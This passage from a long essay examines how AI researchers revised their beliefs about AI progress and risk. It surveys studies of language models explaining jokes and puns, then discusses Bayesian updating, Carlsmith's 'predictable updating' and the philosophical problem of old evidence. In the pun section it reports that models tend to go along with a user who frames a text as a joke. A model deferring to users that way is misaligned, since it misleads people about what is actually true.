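Other researchers have questioned whether a jump in a score is the right thing to look for. Melanie Mitchell, who had opposed Bengio in the Toronto debate, co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which sets a stricter standard, under which an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself internally in a way that gives researchers a simpler explanation of what it does. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested against it. By July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommended that researchers also check whether a jump persists when the prompt changes, and whether it appears only because they have averaged easy and hard questions together.

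Schaeffer's explanation is convincing for arithmetic, and probably for many other cases. But it is less reassuring than Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, made it sound with the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". A bookkeeper has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, so for the bookkeeper the ability still arrives quite suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a score has to be judged by whether it reflects mastery of the task.

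A smooth curve also helps only people who are already measuring the right thing. Schaeffer and colleagues could show steady progress at addition because they knew to test it. If nobody had written a test for a task, someone who wanted to know in late 2022 whether a model could do it had little choice but to try it.

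## Tests of whether language models can explain jokes

Hinton tested what models could do by asking them to explain jokes. He said on a podcast in June 2025 that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman, Thorne and Lin quote this remark in *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computers and humour. They argue that explanations are worth taking seriously because a program can guess correctly half the time whether a sentence is a joke, but it is almost impossible to produce a coherent explanation of one by accident.

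That rules out luck, but a language model might still explain jokes without understanding them. It has been trained on an enormous number of jokes, some with explanations, and might be reusing those.

### Google's six jokes

The Google researchers who built PaLM tried to deal with this problem by writing new jokes. Their prompt gave two example jokes with explanations, followed by a new joke for PaLM to explain. One example joke was that kleptomaniacs take things literally, and the other advised borrowing money from a pessimist, who won't expect it back. The examples showed what sort of answer the researchers wanted but contained no information about the new joke.

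The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that they wrote all the jokes themselves. PaLM therefore could not have copied an explanation of the same joke. But the researchers conceded that the jokes shared "abstract premises" with existing ones, such as wordplay and reversed expectations, so PaLM's training data could have included explanations of similar jokes. In Google's announcement, Narang and Chowdhery called PaLM's explanations high quality but didn't say how the printed ones were chosen.

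In one of the six jokes, the speaker explains why he and his partner are a good match. He gets excited when he smells food and becomes very alert when the doorbell rings, while his girlfriend Shelley is ecstatic to see somebody she last saw five hours ago. The word "dog" never appears in the joke, but PaLM's explanation correctly identified dogs as the subject and matched the couple's habits to those of dogs. It left out the last step, that the two suit each other because they both behave like dogs.

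Another joke is about someone who restarts a neural network 10,000 times from random starting points, each determined by a number called a seed. Colleagues accuse him of overfitting, which means tuning a model so closely to particular data that its results don't hold up elsewhere, and he concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished". Someone who keeps the best of 10,000 results may just have found a lucky seed.

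I think PaLM only half explained the joke. It recognised the pun on "no good deed goes unpunished" and knew roughly what a seed was, but it wrongly said that a good seed is one that produces a good random number generator, and it didn't explain the accusation. Google didn't say how many jokes the researchers had tried before they picked six, so the six may not be typical.

### The same jokes on GPT-3

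Days later, a member of an online AI forum gave the same prompts to a version of GPT-3 and posted its first answer to each joke.

GPT-3's explanation missed the dogs. It treated the joke as two jokes about couples with different personalities, the second about a pessimist and an optimist. The joke has no pessimist, so GPT-3 probably took one from the worked example about borrowing money. For the seed joke, it generated a long passage that never mentioned the proverb and instead described gradient descent, a standard method of training neural networks, and how it can get stuck.

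GPT-3 did better on some of the other jokes. It gave the gist of one about losing an evening to a new language model. Its explanation of another was muddled, but included the point that a traveller had changed a flight to avoid a stepfather's poetry reading. A third joke compared reading *War and Peace* with reviewing all of an intern's code. GPT-3's explanation started well, but then misinterpreted "CL", Google's jargon for a change to its code, as "cover letter", and said that the intern's project must have been small. Forum readers also disagreed about why that joke, which the tester had written, was funny.

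The last joke is a question about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella, followed by a description of each. PaLM classified it as an anti-joke, in which the humour comes from the missing punch line. GPT-3 at first returned nothing. When the tester added the word "Explanation:" to the prompt, it generated the explanation that zebras and umbrellas both protect you.

The dog joke shows that PaLM could, at least once, work out what a joke was about without being told, but six jokes are too few to show how often it would succeed. Even if Google had printed the first six it tried, a model that explains only 60% of such jokes would get all six right about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The comparison may also have favoured PaLM, because the tester published all of GPT-3's answers and Google may have published only PaLM's best.

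Still, GPT-3's worst answers were far from right, and selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Someone who had tried jokes on GPT-3 and then on PaLM would have had good reason to think the models had improved. The benchmarks in Finnveden's trend lines didn't test joke explanations.

### How models compare with people

*The New Yorker* regularly prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), Hessel, Marasović and colleagues turned 14 years of these contests into tests for AI, and they added GPT-4 when it came out. In the hardest test, a model had to explain why a caption was funny. People had already done part of this work for GPT-4, which was given their written descriptions of the cartoons, including what was odd about each scene.

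For each of 130 cartoons, three raters compared GPT-4's explanation with one by a person, without knowing which was which. They preferred the person's in 68% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the two were equally good. In an earlier round with a specially trained GPT-3, the person's explanation was preferred 88% of the time. When raters compared the two models directly, with each model given the same five worked examples, they preferred GPT-4's explanation in 93% of cases.

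All three raters preferred the person's explanation for 39 of the cartoons, usually because GPT-4 had misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says he isn't a big fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 misidentified the hole as the modern architecture.

These figures overstate how well people in general explain jokes. One of the researchers wrote most of the human explanations and skipped cartoons that they didn't understand. The team had also paid members of the public to write explanations, but found the results unsatisfactory. GPT-4 therefore lost to a practised writer, and might have done better against an ordinary reader.

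The choice of people matters just as much in an easier test, picking the right caption for a cartoon from five. Hessel and colleagues recorded a human score of 94%, but two of their three participants had co-written the study and the third knew the project. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people for *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, and the non-experts scored only 53%, while one professional caption writer got everything right. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 83% working directly from the cartoon images.

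o3 was much better than non-experts at this but worse than an expert. It was less impressive at judging which of two captions for the same cartoon readers had found funnier. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for the non-experts and 50% for guessing.

A model could also pick the right caption without getting the joke. One cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat. The right caption contains the word "single-celled", while the others mention things like bars and medical bills, so a model could choose correctly from the vocabulary alone. Vural and colleagues add that o3 may have been unusually familiar with *New Yorker* material.

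For *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Loakman, Thorne and Lin went back to written jokes. They collected 600, 150 of each of four kinds, and asked eight models to explain each one in full. One of the researchers spent about 40 hours scoring the 4,800 explanations out of five for accuracy and for completeness. An explanation passed if it scored at least four on both. Two students scored a sample of 320, and their passes and fails matched the researcher's about 80% of the time.

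- Puns on one word with two meanings were the easiest, such as one on "croaked", which can describe a way of speaking or mean "died".
- Puns on two words that sound alike were harder. The models learn from spelling, so they have to infer what words sound like.
- Popular jokes from the website Reddit were harder still, even those that needed only common sense.
- Reddit jokes about news and celebrities were the hardest, though not by much.

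OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, but no model could reliably explain all four kinds of joke. Larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same company. Two models trained to reason at length before answering did worse than most of the others, perhaps because their training had concentrated on mathematics and code.

One joke was that teenagers had made Tide, a brand of laundry detergent, rich enough to advertise at the Super Bowl. It depends on a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared one another to eat detergent capsules. The explanations from the larger models the researchers compared on this joke all mentioned the craze. The explanation from GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was that teenagers are messy eaters. That is a bad explanation, but many people who had never heard of the craze would do no better. A model's failure on a topical joke may only show that it lacks information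 about the news.

A correct explanation can also be hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the joke in training. All the Reddit jokes dated from 2008 to 2019, and Loakman and colleagues think the models had probably seen most of them. But explanations of the jokes were rare online, so the models are unlikely to have copied many of their passing explanations.

### Sentences that only look like jokes

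Almost all of these tests used real jokes, so a model that would invent an explanation for anything, joke or not, could do well on them. Such a model could also have passed Hinton's test.

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, found ChatGPT doing this in early 2023, around the time Bengio was trying it. They first asked it repeatedly for a joke. More than 90% of the 1,008 jokes it gave were repeats of the same 25, all of which already existed, and four of those made up about half the total. It told one joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, 140 times.

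ChatGPT explained 23 of the 25 jokes correctly. It recognised that the chicken crossing the road is an anti-joke. But it failed to explain a joke about a chicken that crosses the playground "to get to the other slide". It missed the connection with the famous joke and brought in sliding in baseball. One of ChatGPT's own failed jokes has a cookie going to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", which means nothing. When asked why this was funny, ChatGPT confidently said it was a pun on "categorized".

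Jentzsch and Kersting then edited the 25 jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each one was. When they removed the wordplay but kept the question-and-answer form and the silly subject, ChatGPT still called nearly half of the results jokes. When they kept the wordplay but rewrote each joke as a single sentence, it failed to recognise about half of them as jokes. It never called something a joke when only the form or only the subject was left. So its answers depended partly on the wordplay, but also on the form and subject. The second test was a little unfair to ChatGPT, because "a statement of cause and effect" is a reasonable answer to the question it was asked.

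*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) reports a stricter version of this experiment with seven newer models. One set of 1,200 texts used phrases that often introduce puns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just...", but only half the texts contained a pun. In this set, 80% of the texts that GPT-4o called puns were puns, compared with about 98% in an ordinary collection.

They also ruined each of 200 puns in four ways by replacing the word that made it work. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". GPT-4o was the best of the seven models overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement, like "brag gone". Its best result was 59%, for replacements like "prolong", which keep the pun's second meaning. All the models rejected at least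 80% of random sentences, so they weren't calling everything a pun.

The study doesn't include a human score for the ruined puns, and a person who knows the original might well call "brag gone" a bad pun. But that can't explain all of the models' mistakes. Five native English speakers reviewed 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that in 66, at least one of the meanings it proposed didn't fit the sentence.

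*I See What You Did There* (2026) reported that models released in late 2025 had a similar weakness with puns that combine words and pictures. The results below are for puns on words that sound alike, with a prompt that nudged the model towards finding a pun. A model that called everything a pun would average 50%.

| Model | Task | Real puns accepted | Non-puns rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
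| GPT-5.1 | Say whether there is a pun | 93% | 38% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Find the words that make the pun | 97% | 25% | 61% |
| Claude | Say whether there is a pun | 97% | 13% | 55% |

The nudge made a large difference. Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model, rejected only 5% of the non-puns with this prompt, but about 65% when the prompt nudged it in the opposite direction. GPT-5.1's rejection rate rose from 38% to about 58%. Asking for an explanation could also help. In that version, one of the models rejected 91% of the non-puns while still accepting 79% of the real puns.

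What looks like a failure to understand humour may partly be a different fault, a habit of going along with the user. Hofstadter's nonsense questions had shown much the same habit, since GPT-3 often objected to them once users told it that it could. Similarly, when Jentzsch and Kersting asked about the cookie, they began by calling the text a joke and asking why it was funny.

These are the most recent results in this section for named models, but newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the scores may well be out of date. Researchers were still working on puns in September 2026, when *PunGraph* proposed helping models with a graph that links words by sound and meaning.

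### Understanding or familiar patterns?

One interpretation of a model's success at explaining jokes is that the model must understand something, because the explanation depends on facts that the joke leaves out. *Jokes Aside* (2026) takes roughly this view of a model that could tailor jokes to a subject, and says this ability strongly suggests the model had learned "some mechanisms of humor". The study adds that nobody can yet tell from the model's inner workings what those mechanisms are.

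On the second reading, the model has seen thousands of puns and has learned the usual form of an explanation. It spots the odd word, finds a common phrase that resembles it and fills in the rest. *Harm or Humor* (2026) says that models often rely on memorised patterns, and that a small change of wording can break their apparent understanding, but it cites Jentzsch and Kersting, Zangari and Marcuzzo, and Loakman and colleagues for this rather than presenting new evidence.

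Pattern matching explains PaLM's answer to the seed joke well. PaLM needed only to notice that the punch line was one letter away from a proverb, and it explained the rest of the joke poorly. Pattern matching is a weaker explanation for its answer to the dog joke, which had no phrase to recognise. PaLM may have reached that answer by association, since people often write about dogs, doorbells and food together. But a person would probably use association too, so this wouldn't show that PaLM failed to understand the joke.

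In a talk abstract published by Hempelmann, Rayz and colleagues (2025), the humour scholar Salvatore Attardo objects to people using humour as "a sort of Humorous Turing test", as though a machine that gets jokes must be truly human. This is a fair criticism of some of the excitement about PaLM. It matters less to Hinton's argument about copying, which depends on the machine being intelligent but not on it resembling a person.

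Editing a joke could help distinguish the two readings. If a model understands the joke, it should still be able to explain it after a rewording that keeps the point, and should notice when changing one word destroys the point. If it relies on familiar patterns, it may fail to explain the reworded joke and may explain the ruined one as if it still worked. The jokes have to be new, and people need to take the same test, because they also miss jokes and see ones that aren't there.

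The evidence so far suggests that ChatGPT in early 2023 and GPT-4o relied heavily on patterns, at least for puns. They didn't rely on patterns alone, since ChatGPT stopped calling sentences jokes when only the question-and-answer form was left, and GPT-4o rejected more than a few of the ruined puns. None of these experiments included PaLM, and puns are a narrow kind of humour that suits language models badly because they can't hear. Anyone with access to PaLM in 2022 could have run a rough version of the test in an afternoon by changing one word in a joke it had just explained and asking again.

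## How far a first-hand test should move a belief

Suppose somebody had tried PaLM on edited jokes in 2022 and it had done well. Probability theory alone isn't enough to work out how much closer they should then have thought human-level AI was, because it doesn't supply the starting numbers. But it does determine how far a given observation should move those numbers.

The usual tool is Bayes' rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most philosophers who use it, known as Bayesians, accept two requirements. A person's probabilities for a set of competing possibilities must add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the person should drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up the rest by a common factor. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, this comes to

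odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If E is equally probable whether H is true or false, the ratio is 1 and E should not change the odds of H, however striking E is.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. In early 2022, a researcher gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that scaling up current methods will produce human-level AI within 20 years. Then Google publishes an example of PaLM explaining a joke, and the researcher judges that this result was three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

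Next the researcher gets access to PaLM and tries a joke on it. They already expect this to work because they have read the announcement, so they give it a 95% chance if S is true and 80% otherwise. It works. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds of S to 0.89 and its probability to about 47%.

Now suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if S is true and 2% if it is false. The overall risk is

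P(S) × 20% + (1 − P(S)) × 2%

| Stage | Probability of S | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 20% | 5.6% |
| After reading the published example | 43% | 9.7% |
| After a successful test of their own | 47% | 10.5% |
| If their own test had failed instead | 16% | 4.8% |

The risk nearly doubles without any evidence about safety, which would have changed the 20% or the 2%.

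Most of the increase in the researcher's risk estimate came from reading. The successful test added less than one percentage point because the researcher had already expected it to succeed. The test was still worth doing, since a failure would have cut the probability of S from 43% to 16%.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the researcher thinks explaining a joke requires. Hinton called jokes his litmus test for understanding, so he might have put the ratio for a good explanation at 10 instead of 3, which would take S from 20% to 71%. LeCun expects language models to write well about many subjects whether or not scaling leads to human-level AI, so his ratio would be close to 1, and no number of explained jokes would change his estimate much.

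An enthusiastic user can also mistakenly count the same evidence repeatedly. If the researcher tries ten jokes and multiplies the odds of S by 1.19 each time, the probability of S reaches 81%. But ten good explanations mostly show that PaLM can explain jokes like these. Once it has explained two or three, the researcher should expect it to explain the next one whether S is true or false, so each further success should multiply the odds by a number closer to 1.

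### Chosen examples and fresh ones

The researcher may have given the published example too much weight. Google printed six explanations without saying how many jokes its staff had tried. If they tried 40 on a model that explains only 30% of jokes well, they could expect about 12 good explanations and would have about a 99% chance of getting at least six. A model that explains 90% well would be practically certain to produce six. A reader who knew the six were chosen from 40 attempts would learn almost nothing from them about which kind of model it was.

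Six fresh jokes are a much better test than six examples chosen from 40. A model that explains 30% of jokes would explain all six fresh ones with probability 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, while a model that explains 90% would do so with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. The likelihood ratio is 729. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely would then be 99.9% sure they had the better one. Six examples chosen from 40 would leave them at about 50%.

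This is the clearest way that using a model can provide information an announcement doesn't. It matters most to a reader who distrusts the announcement. If our researcher had ignored Google's example entirely, their own successful test would have been the first evidence they accepted. It might then have had the ratio of 3 that the example had before, and so moved their belief as much as reading did in the table.

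However, the ratio of 729 applies only to how well the model explains jokes. Even if the researcher becomes certain that PaLM is excellent at explaining jokes, the probability of S rises only to the extent that excellent explanations are more likely if S is true than if it is false.

Users can also select examples without meaning to. Someone who tries 20 jokes and remembers only the six best explanations is left with the kind of examples a publicist would pick. To avoid this, they have to choose the jokes beforehand, count the failures, and decide what counts as a good explanation before reading any. We don't know how many jokes Hinton tried or how many explanations PaLM got wrong, so we can't say how strong his test was.

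Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Bengio began by looking for ChatGPT's failures, and a determined critic will find some in any imperfect system. A model that is right 90% of the time has a more than 98% chance of making at least one mistake in 40 attempts. So the failures Bengio found in his first weeks were weaker evidence than they looked, and he was right not to rely on them for long.

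### Carlsmith's head and gut

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes being alarmed by AI progress he already expected. He had been thinking about AI risk for more than five years, knew about scaling laws, and had no particular theory about why progress would stop. Given his explicit beliefs, the language models of 2023 were not very surprising, and he thinks they should not have been. But when he first played with one, he reacted at a gut level as though he had just found out that AI was real.

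Carlsmith gives another example. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith looked at a picture of the town, he felt it was more likely than before that he was living in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that there would soon be AI agents in simulated worlds, and he had not doubted it.

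Carlsmith uses a friend's phrase for this, "noticing your non-confusion". If you expected something intellectually but it still astonishes you, your gut expectations probably didn't reflect information you had.

A first-hand test can also move a belief because the person had never thought through information they already had. In the forum post *Briefly how I’ve updated since ChatGPT*, the writer recalls expecting language models to become agents, if they ever did, through complicated changes during training. After ChatGPT, the writer thought it much more likely that people would simply turn them into agents on purpose, because agents are useful. When a reader asked why this had been a surprise, the writer admitted to never having thought about it in detail, and said that it would have been obvious to anyone who asked the question "head-on".

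Carlsmith's main example shows how a belief can be too low because the situation is hard to imagine. He uses "doom" to mean an existential catastrophe from AI that people have failed to align with their aims, so misuse doesn't count. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6, which was several years off when he wrote, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability of doom today should then be

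0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away, and a frightening machine that you can't picture doesn't frighten you much. So you guess that you would put doom at only 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart, and you get

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

When GPT-6 arrives, you have a gut reaction and move to 50% anyway, even though it has done nothing you didn't expect. You were wrong about what your own opinion would be.

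Somebody could in principle make money out of you. Today you would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. You think the ticket will be worth $20 by then. When the time comes you think it is worth $50, and you have to hand it over for $30. (Collecting on such a bet would be awkward, as Carlsmith acknowledges.)

He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. That implies about an 8% chance of doom if the AI is built, so he was predicting that he could look at machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he noticed this, he realised he would be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled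 his estimate.

### When a change of mind is predictable

People sometimes conclude from arguments like this that a rational person can never predict which way their beliefs will move. They reason that if you expect to become more worried, you should become more worried now.

Carlsmith uses an election to explain why this is wrong. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won and are about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that your confidence will rise to 100%, but you can't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. The average of your possible future levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal your current confidence.

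Our researcher was in a similar position just before trying PaLM. They gave S a 43% probability. They had an 86% chance of seeing a success, which would raise that figure by about four points, and a 14% chance of seeing a failure, which would lower it by about 27. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out.

This requirement limits the chance you can give to becoming much more worried. If your probability for some disaster is p, and you think there is a chance q that it will one day be at least x times as high, then your average future probability is at least q × x × p. Since that average has to equal p, q can't be more than 1/x. So you can't consistently give more than a 50% chance to your probability doubling, or more than 10% to its rising tenfold.

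The limit is strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to David Thorstad, a critic of AI risk who put the probability of doom at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it to 0.2%.

A related limit applies to people who followed the trends. If you gave at least a 50% chance to a model as impressive as GPT-4, then seeing GPT-4 can at most double your probability of catastrophe. This is because

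P(catastrophe if GPT-4 is this good) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(GPT-4 is this good)

GPT-4's test scores were roughly on trend, so someone who had been following that trend and raised their probability from 1% to 20% after using the model was probably correcting an earlier mistake, unless they had also learned something else.

A steady, modest rise in worry needs no such explanation. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After one mile you will see a sign if the river is safe. You expect not to see it, and if you don't, your chance of dying will rise to 10%. You can expect this rise while still believing that you will probably survive.

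Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely this century, and probably safe, may be in a similar position to the person in the boat. They should get somewhat more worried as the years pass and progress doesn't stall. But missing the sign raises the boater's estimate of the danger only from 8% to 10%, and a boater who reaches 50% should ask what else they have learned about the waterfall.

Carlsmith acknowledges that people don't have a complete set of probabilities for everything they might later think. His own worry varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at a time, so different considerations stand out on different days. Carlsmith also warns against using these limits to defend an old number. If you said 0.1% last year and 10% now seems right, it is better to say "oops" than to choose a lower number for consistency.

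### Should you trust the frightened version of yourself?

Carlsmith's example works only if the 50% you would reach on meeting GPT-6 is a better estimate than your current, lower one. He acknowledges that someone with a fear of flying can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once aboard, but that this is no reason to think it more likely today. Using an alarming chatbot may likewise raise people's estimates of the danger without making them more accurate.

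Carlsmith replies that it is a judgment call, and gives two reasons for usually siding with his later self. His later self will have more data, having lived through years that he can only guess at now. He also thinks some things are hard to grasp from a distance. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. Similarly, people who know that they will die still learn something when a doctor shows them the scan.

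His rule also works in the other direction. If he meets an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he thinks his present self should defer to that reaction. But he notes that people quickly get used to machines doing things that once seemed like science fiction, so a calm reaction up close can come from habit.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his future self isn't passing anything back to him. Only the present Carlsmith is reasoning, from reasons he already has. That is correct, but it only slightly weakens the argument, because imagining how you would react to a machine is a way to find out which of your present reasons you have been ignoring, much as imagining the drive home can remind you that the car needs petrol.

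A nervous passenger learns hardly anything about the safety of aircraft from sitting in one, and anybody can look up crash statistics. The soldier, though, sees things that the casualty count leaves out. Someone using a chatbot is more like the soldier when judging what the system can do, because they watch it succeed or fail at tasks that may not be in any benchmark. But a conversation can't show them whether people will be able to control its successors, so on that question they are more like the passenger.

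Carlsmith could answer that superintelligent AI has no crash statistics, so we have nothing better to consult than imagination. That is a fair reason to take the close-up reaction into account, but also to give it wide error bars. Psychologists have run experiments on whether vivid information generally makes people's estimates better or worse.

### The problem of old evidence

Carlsmith argues in his essay that a gut feeling of surprise is usually a sign of an earlier mistake. Philosophers of science have a well-known example of someone who rightly changed his mind without any new observations.

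In 1915 Albert Einstein had just developed general relativity, his theory of gravity. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves at a rate that Newton's theory didn't explain. Einstein calculated that his own theory did explain it, and this made him more confident in the theory even though he had made no new observations.

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that, under Bayes' rule, evidence that is already known seems unable to support a theory. If Einstein already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, he gave that observation a probability of 1. It has that probability whether general relativity is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the theory gains nothing. Glymour considered this absurd, because scientists argue from old evidence all the time. Copernicus used observations that were thousands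 of years old, and Newton used laws that Kepler had published long before.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), replied that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory implied Mercury's orbit, not because of the orbit itself. The usual Bayesian framework can't represent such a discovery because it describes a "logically omniscient" reasoner, who immediately sees every consequence of every belief. Old evidence really is useless to that reasoner, who took it into account as soon as they thought of the theory. But people need time to work things out, and Garber argued that not knowing the first prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

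On Garber's account, a person can apply Bayes' rule to the discovery itself. For example, again with invented numbers, a scientist might give a theory a 20% chance of being true. They think they have a 60% chance of finding that the theory explains an old puzzle if it is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. When they find that it does explain the puzzle, the ratio is 3 and their confidence in the theory rises to 43%, as it would after a successful experiment with the same ratio.

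But he adds that a theory designed specifically to fit a known fact deserves no extra credit for fitting it, because the scientist knew from the start that it would and has already allowed for this.

Philosophers disagree about Garber's solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an internal tension in the solution, which lets people be unsure of logical truths but relies on a theory of probability that seems to require certainty about them. Colin Howson argues that solutions like Garber's can't work, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can deal with the problem without them. Later philosophers tried to extend Garber's approach to theories that make an old fact likely without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* concludes that these extensions are unsound or poorly motivated. This conclusion matters here because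 nothing anyone knew about language models in 2023 strictly implied that AI was or wasn't dangerous.

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers gives a simpler reply in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. He suggests that the evidence was unrecognised rather than old, because scientists had wrongly judged the likelihood ratio to be 1 and saw that it was much larger when they thought harder. He also rejects the idea that a known fact must be given a probability of 1. Suppose a notorious cheat threw four sixes in seven rolls yesterday. You know it happened, but you can still ask how likely it was. The chance is about 1.6% with a fair die and about 27% with a die that lands on six half the time. The result is about 17 times as likely with the loaded die, which is evidence of cheating however long ago the game took place.

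*Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher, 2021) offers the explanation that people don't keep everything they know in one place. If someone asks you to name a country with three u's, you may be stuck, but if they ask whether Uruguay has three u's, you say yes at once. You had the information, but the first question didn't bring it to mind. Fleisher proposes modelling a mind as several compartments, each with its own probabilities and its own share of background knowledge. To evaluate a theory, you set up a compartment that leaves out the fact in question, then see what difference it makes to put the fact back.

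This is quite close to Carlsmith's distinction between head and gut, and to Grace's suggestion about holding only some evidence in mind. Fleisher recognises the danger that anyone could excuse any change of mind by inventing a compartment to fit it, so he wants a person's basic standards of evidence to be the same, or at least similar, in all their compartments.

These philosophers disagree about how to represent Einstein's change of mind, but they accept it was reasonable. So a person can rationally become more worried about AI without learning new facts about it, as long as they have noticed a real connection they had missed.

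### What fits Bengio

Bengio's surprise at what AI could do was mainly intellectual rather than a gut reaction. He calls ChatGPT's mastery of language "completely unexpected", and GPT-4 undermined a theory about missing ingredients that he had defended in print. Much of this information was already available in published results, but it was new evidence to him because he hadn't taken it in. He updated his beliefs in the ordinary way under Bayes' rule, but later than he could have.

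The size of the change is harder to justify. Taken literally, his old and new ranges imply that his probability of human-level AI within 20 years rose from about 5% to about 95%. That requires a likelihood ratio of 361, or between five and six independent observations with a ratio of 3 each. He had three observations (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own unfinished research), and the first two overlap a great deal. The limit on expected increases also means that he should earlier have given himself no more than about a 5% chance of ever becoming so confident. So his old estimate was probably too low, his new one too high, or both. His later remarks about motivated thinking support the first explanation.

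On danger, the most useful question is how worried Bengio would have said in 2021 that he would be if human-level AI turned out to be 5 to 20 years away. If he would have answered "very", his alarm in 2023 followed directly from his new timeline and Russell's argument, which he had understood in 2019. His comparison with one plus one fits this reading. If he would have answered "slightly", he was making the same mistake as the person in Carlsmith's example who says 20% and later feels 50%.

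His essay gives some support to the second reading, because he says he had understood the argument without digesting it. It also suggests that he had never considered parts of the question, since he writes that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. Bayes' rule is little help to someone in that position, because a person can't use it to raise the probability of a possibility they never gave one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers suggest assigning the new possibility a probability while keeping those of the old ones in the same proportions to each other. They don't have a formula for how much probability to assign.

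Bengio himself uses the word "Bayesian" to describe the humility of taking into account every view that is consistent with facts and logic, including those he disagrees with. He says this humility is incompatible with being certain of doom or dismissing other people's views as science fiction. His own 90% confidence in a range of 5 to 20 years fits this advice poorly.

### What fits Hinton

Old evidence better describes Hinton's change of mind. He was calm about digital copying in January 2023 and alarmed by it a few weeks later. Like Einstein, he had apparently discovered a connection between something he already knew and a hypothesis he had not tested against it.

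Fleisher's compartments help explain this. As an engineer, Hinton knew copying as a convenient way to train a network on many computers, but he may not have had it in mind when he thought about whether machines would overtake people. His work on mortal computation then forced him to compare digital hardware with brains directly. In a separate interview in May, he told PBS that a brain runs on about 30 watts, whereas training a digital system takes something like a megawatt. He already knew this in December, but by May he was weighing the brain's low power use against what digital copying made possible.

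PaLM's jokes were ordinary evidence, but they may still help explain Hinton's worry, because the hardware argument, that digital systems can be copied, is frightening only if those systems are intelligent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he had given a 30% chance to language models really understanding things and, if they did, a 10% chance to digital AI soon overtaking people. The chance of both would be 3%. If the jokes raised the first number to 60%, the chance of both would rise to 6%. If the hardware argument instead raised the second to 40%, it would rise to 12%. With both changes, it would be 24%. So he could have been shocked by the jokes in 2022, stayed fairly calm for months, and then become very worried because of the hardware argument.

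Other physicists could repeat Einstein's calculation and check that his theory gave the right figure for Mercury. Hinton's conclusions can't be checked this way, because nobody can calculate from the fact that networks share their weights how soon AI will overtake people, or whether it will be dangerous if it does. Someone can feel that old facts have suddenly fallen into place whether they have noticed a real connection or only found a persuasive story.

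## Experiments on vivid evidence and direct experience

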